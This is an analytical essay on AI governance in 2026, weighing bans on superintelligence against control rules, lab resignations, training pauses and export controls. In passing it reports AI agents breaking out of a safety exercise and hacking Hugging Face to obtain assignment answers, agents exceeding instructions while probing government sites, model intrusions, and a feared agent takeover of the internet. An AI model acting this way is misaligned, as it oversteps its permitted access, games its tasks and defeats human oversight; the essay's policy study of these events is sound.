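The fourth text, a "Manchester Compact", does not exist yet. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out a plan for it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), and Britain will seek agreement on it when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the Compact could include the two states that matter most. But the proposed Compact covers oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use, and does not limit what companies may build.

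| | Who would have to act | What it forbids or requires | Does it name superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Anyone who might build it | Forbids development until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Yes |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | AI companies, governments, UN members | Requires tests before release, shared incident reports and work towards an international institution | No |
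| Paris declaration (November 2026) | The governments, companies and groups that signed | Requires common evaluations and compliance with recognised safety standards | Not in its preamble or its commitment on evaluation |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | G20 members, if they agree | Would require human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Not among its proposed subjects |

None of the four creates a legal duty.

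### How many countries signed the Call

Published counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission a day after the Call appeared. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, gave 22 countries. The list that the Finnish president's office first posted has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission.

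The figure of 22 is probably a count of names, because Aguirre gives it for the day of the first posting. Counting Finland twice would give 21, but the Call was open to further endorsements, so another country may have joined overnight.

The difference hardly matters for judging the norm. Twenty countries are about 10 percent of the UN's 193 members, and a third of the members would be about 65. Even if the Commission's signature counted for all 27 EU members, the total would be only 39, and that would wrongly include France, which had not signed. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed either, as Stanciuc notes. France did sign the Paris declaration in November, which brought the number of countries that had signed at least one of the two texts to 21.

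Reaching 65 signatures would also be a milestone only for the control norm. The leaders who signed the Call have not said that anyone should refrain from building superintelligence, so a researcher cannot count them as early adopters of a prohibition.

### What the American and Chinese governments have said

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have proposed a limit on superintelligence itself, though a prohibition would depend on both. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a ban, and they concede that the political will for one does not yet exist.

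At the UN on 22 September, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the American lead over China, Roll Call reported. He had just said the same about "AI" and "SI", so he was probably using all three terms for the same technology. The remark is therefore better evidence that he sees AI as a race than that he supports a bid for superintelligence specifically. A government that expects the winner to take everything has little reason to hold back.

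Three days later Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders had urged him to seek limits on AI with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had asked for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. The summit produced neither the limits nor the agreement. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the presidents also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was due to meet by November. The Dialogue, like the accord that Trump published the following week, is named after the administration's term for all AI, so it should not count as talks about superintelligence.

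The new safety channel is for handling AI incidents, and China and the United States also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such arrangements can make a race less dangerous without slowing it. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building nuclear weapons.

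The two leaders sounded different in public. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Xi's phrase is closer to the control norm, but it is a general principle that does not specify any actor or action. For example, it leaves open whether Alibaba may pursue superintelligence, which its chief executive announced as a goal in 2025.

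### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September and released the text on 23 September. They were reacting partly to an incident in July. More than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The leaders who signed the Call were also worried about incidents of this kind, but they responded by demanding better testing rather than a ban.

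Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This would have covered AI that was only as capable as people. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the later text covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Even the narrower definition sets a lower bar than the October Statement, which concerns AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

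The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and according to the early summary, companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also have to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

For other advanced AI, the bill is closer to the control norm. It would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, companies could build such systems with a charter from the department.

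Another clause blurs that division. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call mentions the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The first of the six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

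Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors had themselves described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have. The criticism seems right about the bill's wording, and any prohibition faces the same problem. A law that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late, but one that applied early enough to help would probably cover systems people already use. An early threshold also makes violations harder to judge, because a rule that every leading company breaks does little to distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from ordinary AI development.

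Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement. He said on a podcast in November that it could be "a really important priority" in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Such a bill would forbid a method of research instead of a level of capability. It would still be closer to the prohibition norm than to the control norm, because even a careful company would have to stop. OpenAI has said publicly that it directs its research towards self-improvement, so at least one violator would be easy to identify. Drafting the rule would be harder, because companies already use AI for much of their research. Sanders and Casar's bill also offers little to build on, since it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

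The original bill has little chance of passing soon. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Newsweek reported that Sanders repeated his demand for a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

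Others who share the sponsors' worries would not go as far. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supported an AI agency and thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country. His objection applies less to the October Statement, which asks for a prohibition that could be lifted. Campaigners might therefore win more allies with a conditional ban than with a permanent one.

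Earlier American bills show how the idea entered Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) just before the October Statement appeared. It would have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI, which fits the control norm. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. A draft of that bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), written within six months of the October Statement, quotes it among the findings, but to support a different measure from the one the statement called for.

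### Britain considers a ban and declines

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets MPs outside the government make a short case for a new law. Such bills seldom pass without government support.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and politicians from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Only about one in twenty members of the two houses signed, but their range of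 parties makes the idea harder to dismiss as one party's.

Des Browne, a former defence secretary, had argued similarly in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI. He wanted Britain to ban superintelligence on its own soil first and then build a coalition of states. He thought all governments should in principle be able to agree, because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That is true only for governments that expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable, since one that expects to control it may see a decisive advantage in building it first.

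Browne's plan resembles the landmine campaign, in which willing states went ahead without the great powers. Scher and colleagues would instead start with the United States and China and use their influence to bring in everyone else. Their order suits superintelligence better because one capable holdout could defeat the purpose of a ban. A British ban could still give other legislators a working definition to copy, and Britain would be making a real sacrifice if the ban drove AI laboratories out of London.

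The government replied that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. At the end of November, Burnham announced that he would use the G20 presidency to seek the Manchester Compact. He shared the campaigners' fear of losing control but rejected their proposed response. In Stimmer's terms, he accepted their frame and disputed their claim. A researcher can learn more from this refusal than from silence, because the government chose control after legislators had proposed a prohibition. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham also wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI law.

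### Scoring the two norms separately

The cut-offs used for the landmine treaty give the following scores.

| | Prohibition norm | Control norm |
|---|---|---|
| States endorsing it in an international text | Apparently none | 21, or about 11 percent of UN members |
| Concordance | Low | Low |
| Binding rules | None, and two bills that have not become law | No global treaty, but binding law in the European Union |
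| Institutionalization | Low | Medium |

The medium score needs some explanation because the landmine scale was for treaties, and the EU's AI Act is a regional law. It requires companies that offer the most powerful models in the EU's 27 member states to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model needs this treatment if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Sanders and Casar chose the same threshold for their pause, but an American company that crossed it would at first have to stop rather than test its model.

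The two norms score equally for concordance but differ greatly in who supports them. The control norm has the support of 21 governments, Britain is seeking more, and Xi has endorsed its central idea. The American government has accepted part of it through a voluntary accord with six companies. The prohibition norm has the support of campaigners, some legislators and, in many polls, the public, but apparently no government. Giving the critical states more weight would probably widen the gap.

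The prohibition norm could still spread from such low scores, as the landmine ban did after 1991. The landmine ban spread when governments such as Canada's adopted the campaigners' demand. No government has yet done this for superintelligence, and Britain has declined an invitation to do so.

### Whether control leads to prohibition

Supporters of a prohibition could welcome the control norm as a first step. A ban would need inspectors, incident reports and agreed ways of measuring what AI systems can do, and the Call asks governments to start building these. Under the full agreement that Scher and colleagues describe, states would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They would restrict some research and require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips to keep them in monitored facilities. The Call's proposed institution could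 do part of this work, and the researchers suggest reaching their agreement in stages.

A company's promise to control its technology can also become an argument for stopping development. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the bill's sponsors recalled that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to pause or stop development if their technology outpaced their safeguards. The sponsors said this had happened and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to their promises. The companies have already conceded that a failure of control can be a reason to stop, so they can't object to that principle, though they would reply that better safeguards are enough.

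But safety rules can also make building superintelligence respectable. A company that passes the required tests can tell critics that it has done everything responsible governments asked. OpenAI and Microsoft gained some of this protection in Paris, with little change to their plans. Governments can also offer safety rules instead of a ban, as Burnham did. American lawyers made waterboarding easier to defend by limiting how often interrogators could do it to a prisoner, and a licence to build superintelligence could have the same effect.

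The landmine case supports both sides. States agreed on rules for using mines carefully in 1980, and many of them accepted a total ban 17 years later, so the weaker norm did not prevent the stronger one. But Canada had to go outside the original talks to get the ban, and when the American government abandoned most of its limits on mines in 2025, it invoked the weaker 1980 rules as a fallback.

The most important feature of the controls is probably whether they let an outsider refuse permission. Sanders and Casar's department could refuse it, since companies would need its charter to build advanced AI and its approval to release it. If nobody could show that superintelligence was safe, a regulator with that power over its development would in practice be enforcing a prohibition. The Call's institution could only convene states when a system crossed a threshold, and those states might then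 decide to carry on.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted companies to be required to obtain licences before development, and an immediate halt to recursive self-improvement. Licensing is usually a tool of the control norm, but he wanted it strict enough to prevent the most dangerous projects.

The evidence as of autumn 2026 suggests that governments are using control as a substitute for prohibition. Britain's choice is the clearest example, but it took less than three months, a short time in which to judge a norm. The negotiations over the Manchester Compact will be a better test. If the control norm is a step towards prohibition, some governments, including the strongest supporters of the Call, should press for a power to stop development. If they settle for disclosure and oversight, and later cite the Compact as a reason to reject bans,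 the control norm will have made superintelligence easier to build.

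## Penalties and restraint around the leading AI companies

Penalties and restraint usually involve more sacrifice than signing a declaration, so they are stronger evidence of a norm. In 2026 the leading AI companies faced resignations, a lawsuit and an order to withdraw products, and two slowed some of their work. Most of this fits the control norm, though Jacob Coxon's resignation came closest to penalising companies for pursuing superintelligence at all.

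### Who punished the companies, and for what

A penalty is evidence of a norm against building superintelligence only if the punisher would also have objected to a company building it carefully. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide on their own to develop such capabilities.

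That last objection would apply to a careful company too. It resembles the October 2025 Statement, under which builders of superintelligence would have to wait for scientists and the public to agree. But Coxon also accused the companies of acting irresponsibly, which would violate the control norm, so his resignation supports both that norm and the norm against building superintelligence.

Coxon probably lost more by imposing this penalty than the companies did by suffering it. He left the industry, giving up a researcher's high pay about ten weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut. Anthropic lost one employee and some of its reputation. Coxon's protest therefore ranks fairly high on the scale used for He Jiankui's critics, although he was an insider rather than a bystander.

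Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he thought the company was trying its best. Like Craig Mello at He Jiankui's company, he objected without leaving, but he did so far more openly.

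David Robinson, who left OpenAI a few weeks later, was enforcing the control norm. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches. In an *Atlantic* essay of 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and should work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI looks for problems after releasing a system and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports Robinson's argument that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

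Robinson repeated his complaint about OpenAI's culture in a radio interview (Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. A company with a better culture could presumably satisfy Robinson and still build superintelligence.

OpenAI has also dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Bot Mutiny. The dismissals have no reported connection with Robinson's departure, and many companies dismiss people they suspect of leaking. But employees who see a breach of either norm now have a stronger reason to keep quiet, like the scientists He Jiankui confided in.

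On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He was asking other people to impose a penalty, which is a sign of a metanorm. The title makes no exception for the more careful companies, so the appeal seems closer to the prohibition norm than Robinson's essay does. However, someone who thought every leading company fell short of the control norm could give the same advice. A supporter of the control norm also has a good reason to ignore it, because the companies would probably carry on with fewer cautious people. The appeal penalizes the companies only if their staff follow it.

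The plaintiffs in the lawsuit want a remedy much closer to a prohibition. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, *Claims Journal* reported. Their legal argument is narrower, relying on California's laws against unfair business practices and on executives' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those laws were not written to restrict AI development, and Chinese prosecutors likewise had to charge He Jiankui under a law written for another purpose.

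The suit also makes later changes in what executives say harder to interpret. If plaintiffs quote executives' warnings in court, executives have a legal reason to stop giving them. If AI companies had become less candid about danger by 2027, researchers would have to consider whether lawyers had advised this before inferring anything about stigma.

The most expensive penalty probably came from the US government. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. By the end of July, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. Nineteen days of revenue at about that rate would be roughly $3.4 billion, but the actual loss must have been much smaller because Anthropic could still sell its other models.

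Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and there is no sign that the department told Anthropic to stop training more powerful models. *Lawfare* described the government's new power over releases as a de facto licensing system. Such a system could support the control norm if companies knew what it required. But in November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Other companies could therefore learn little from Anthropic's experience except that officials might intervene.

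| Action in 2026 | Who imposed the penalty | Cost to the companies | Reason given | Norm it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models withdrawn, June | US Commerce Department | 19 days without Anthropic's two best products | Export control | Neither clearly, perhaps control |
| Coxon's resignation, September | An employee | One researcher and bad publicity | Companies are racing to superintelligence and should not decide this alone | Partly prohibition, partly control |
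| Robinson's resignation, October | An employee | One safety leader and bad publicity | OpenAI is not careful enough | Control |
| Bengio's appeal, October | An outside scientist | None unless staff leave | People who prioritise safety should not work there | Unclear |
| Lawsuit, November | Public Citizen and other non-profits | Legal fees and the risk of an order to stop | Unfair business practices that threaten the public | Prohibition in the remedy, less clearly in the argument |

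The people who objected to superintelligence itself had little power over the companies. The government had a great deal of power over them, but it objected to something else. Investors also had power, and they were still willing to buy Anthropic's shares in November, two months after Coxon's accusation.

### Words and promises

Restraint is easier to judge when we separate what people said from what they promised and what they gave up. *Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research, appeared on 28 July with more than 1,100 signatures. Each person probably risked little by signing, because there were so many signatories and some were senior. They also asked only for the means to slow down, so anyone could sign and keep working at full speed.

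Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which made him worry that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

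Amodei wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". "If at all" allows for a prohibition, but the rest of his plan is about control. He said pacing does not mean halting training and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first, because the other two need partners.

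Rival executives quickly agreed with Amodei. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call, and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to *Axios*. But a company that supports a joint slowdown loses nothing if its rivals refuse to join, and it may not lose much if they join. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The executives' support is therefore weak evidence that they would sacrifice anything for either norm.

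On 30 November Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a government power to block risky training. The power to block training comes closest to a prohibition, as does the licensing power in Sanders and Casar's bill. But Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expected great benefits, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

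This is a promise of something like a prohibition under a stated condition, but Anthropic would decide whether the condition had been met. The company also promised an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. That is roughly four to six times as long, though the two rules may not cover exactly the same models. Amodei seems willing to accept much more restraint if the law also binds his competitors.

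Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic's promises do too little. Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's good practices, and believes this works best when Anthropic is ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's lead also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence. If he is right, Anthropic's restraint could make the race look respectable, as safety rules could.

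### What the companies gave up

The most convincing sacrifice is Anthropic's delay of its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

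OpenAI also slowed down, but only after its own systems had misbehaved. In August it paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules.

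The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. *Slamming on the Brakes*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Liu 刘, 2026), reports that OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. The company then resumed some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

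OpenAI also took on a continuing expense. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, so a fixed amount of computing power could support only about 83 percent (1/1.2) as much of that activity as before. This may be better evidence of commitment than a two-week pause, because the expense lasts as long as the monitoring does.

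A second pause followed on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to need further pauses, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Three days later, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

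These decisions count as costly compliance only if nobody forced the companies to make them, which is doubtful in OpenAI's case. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take a company's best models off the market, and lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before executives met President Trump at the White House. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of costly compliance because, although Anthropic faced the same government, it had no recent incident to answer for.

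Both companies were following the control norm. They delayed work until, in their own judgment, their safeguards had improved enough. A six-week delay only postpones a training run, so none of these delays shows that anyone feels bound not to build superintelligence.

OpenAI's postponed share offering involves much more money but is weaker evidence. On 11 September Altman told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment to go public, and ruled out doing so in 2026. An offering could have valued the company at $1 trillion (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Altman argued that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions not obviously in its shareholders' interests. This is sensible, since new shareholders might well object to a long pause in training.

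But *The New York Times* had reported in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 IPO. A major consideration then was SpaceX's offering, after which its share price rose and quickly fell. OpenAI's finances were another reason to wait. Liu reports that its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, on revenue of $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's second-quarter revenue exceeded $11.5 billion. The *Fortune* columnist Allie Garfinkle took the safety fears seriously, but wondered whether executives found it easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns (Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

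Even if Altman gave his real reason for keeping OpenAI private, staying private does not itself slow research. It might make later restraint easier, and a researcher could check whether OpenAI then showed any. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and still announced a training delay less than two weeks later, so a company does not have to stay private to slow down.

### Other reasons to slow down

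Competition could explain why the leading company wants everyone to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing. It was also preparing its share offering, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters, and was boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doubts that the industry should police itself.

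Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to serve its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed and adds that circumstances sometimes left Anthropic little choice. Competition seems to explain the calls for a joint slowdown better than it does the six-week delay, because a company that cared only about its lead would have little reason to delay alone.

A company may also have practical reasons to pause. Some of the sceptics Liu quotes suspected that OpenAI's August pause was marketing, or that laboratories would start using safety to excuse disappointing training runs. Outsiders can't easily distinguish such a pause from one made for safety. OpenAI was also short of computing power. In the same week that Altman raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rivals, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI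 seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Less training could have freed some chips for paying customers, making a pause less costly or even profitable.

*Axios* reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term here means that an established company is shaping the rules to suit itself, usually by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Amodei had written in September that Anthropic supports well-considered regulation even when doing so brings such accusations.

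Amodei has a better answer in the details of his plan. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from being sued. A company seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite. Still, a company with Anthropic's revenue can more easily afford audits and resident evaluators, so the plan could harm smaller rivals whether or not he intends it to.

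Sacks's explanation would be much less plausible if Amodei had asked for a ban on superintelligence, which he has not. A leading company can profit from licensing rules that keep competitors out, but it has little to gain from a law that stops its own main project. Executives who supported a ban would be more credible than those who support tests and audits.

Fear of lawsuits fits OpenAI's two training pauses fairly well. Both followed incidents in which its agents had intruded on other organisations' systems or exceeded their instructions, and continuing as before might have looked careless in court. Public Citizen's suit came too late to explain the pauses, but OpenAI did not need it to see the risk. Fear of lawsuits fits Anthropic's delay less well because no new incident had prompted it, although in July Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions by its models.

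The companies mostly cite security. Anthropic wanted to prevent theft of its model, and OpenAI wanted to contain models that could hack. This is compatible with the control norm, which requires such precautions, but it is partly self-interest. Anthropic's weights are its most valuable product, so it spent some of the six weeks protecting its own property. The time spent on alignment is better evidence of a norm, though customers also prefer AI systems that follow instructions.

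### Keeping the strongest models internal

In late November, more than two dozen sources described a debate about unreleased models. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be safely released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) lists three options that staff were discussing: keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

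Only the last option would follow the prohibition norm, and neither company had announced a plan to adopt any of the options. OpenAI told *Axios* that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back.

A company that keeps a model for internal use is not necessarily showing restraint. It gives up sales and protects the public from misuse, but it has still built the model, and it may benefit more from using it than from selling it. A model that speeds up AI research could help the company build a better one while competitors have nothing to copy. In that case, the company would be giving up some revenue now for a larger lead later.

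The company could also conceal such a model's abilities more easily, since the tests in the Call for Control might not cover them. If it hid only the technical details, and only from competitors, commercial advantage would be enough to explain the secrecy. If it also hid the model's abilities from regulators or its own board, it would be evading the control norm or trying to avoid being discredited for what it had built.

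The following observations would help to decide between restraint and concealment.

| What to check | If the company is showing restraint | If it is concealing a continued race |
|---|---|---|
| How staff use the model | For safety tests and defensive work | To design and train its successor |
| The next large training run | The company postpones or shrinks it | It starts on schedule |
| What the company discloses | That the model exists, and how it did on dangerous tasks | Little, until someone leaks it |
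| What outside evaluators can do | Examine the model and publish their findings | See only released models, or face heavy redactions |
| What happens when a rival sells an equally strong model | The company still holds back | It releases its own |

The first two checks matter most for the prohibition norm, and they require records of how a company uses its computing power. Outsiders may soon be able to see some of these records. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI agreed to admit four outside assessors, who publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

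Anthropic's 14-day wait already partly answers the first check. The wait starts when the company finishes training a model, whether or not it plans to sell the model, and afterwards staff may use the model to make its successors more capable. An unreleased model could therefore still help Anthropic build superintelligence after two weeks.

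## Comparing the cases, and the signs that would count against a norm

The indicators often conflict. In 2026 some AI executives began to make excuses and two companies delayed training, but neither company gave up its goals and no government appears to have called for a ban. The table compares the four AI cases with the four historical ones, and combines concordance and institutionalization as "written rules".

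| Case | Justification | Renaming and concealment | Written rules | Penalties | Costly compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Officials complained privately about a rule they wanted to escape | Little, apart from a secret study of nuclear options | No treaty against use when the norm formed | No wartime use after 1945 to punish | Some in Vietnam, at a disputed cost |
| Torture after 2001 | Officials denied that their methods were torture | Mild names, and secrets kept from colleagues | A complete ban already in force | Some allies reduced cooperation | The United States broke the ban |
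| Landmines | American officials explained their exceptions, less apologetically by 2025 | Little among the countries that left | A treaty five years after the campaign began | Regret, but no penalties | Norway stayed, but five other neighbours of Russia left |
| Gene-edited babies | He Jiankui said ethics were on his side | Forged papers, but openness with colleagues | Guidelines before the births, a criminal offence afterwards | Prison, partly for other wrongs | Some, such as licence fees forgone |
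| Company statements | More excuses in 2026, mostly for speed and self-improvement | Little, with the goal in company names | None | Complaints about how rivals build | No company clearly dropped the goal |
| US name and accord | Pride in the technology | A grander name instead of a milder one | Voluntary rules for building with care | None so far | Little |
| Declarations and bills | Fear of losing control | No clear example | No ban in force, but control rules in the EU | None for seeking superintelligence | No state gave up a bid |
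| Penalties and restraint | Safety and security | Possible, in unreleased models | Company promises | Resignations, a lawsuit and one forced withdrawal | Delays of weeks |

### Which indicators came early, and which misled

The best early evidence of a norm is a change in the reasons people give for what they do. By 1950, 18 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, American officials had to defend the idea of using nuclear weapons. The United States was asking for a Korean exception to the landmine treaty before the treaty opened for signature.

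Euphemisms appeared late in these cases, because people need a milder name for a practice only once the usual name discredits them. The CIA adopted the term "enhanced interrogation techniques" after decades of agreement that torture was wrong, and Japan called its whaling scientific research after the whaling moratorium. The lack of euphemisms for superintelligence in 2025 therefore rules out a mature norm but is only weak evidence against a new one.

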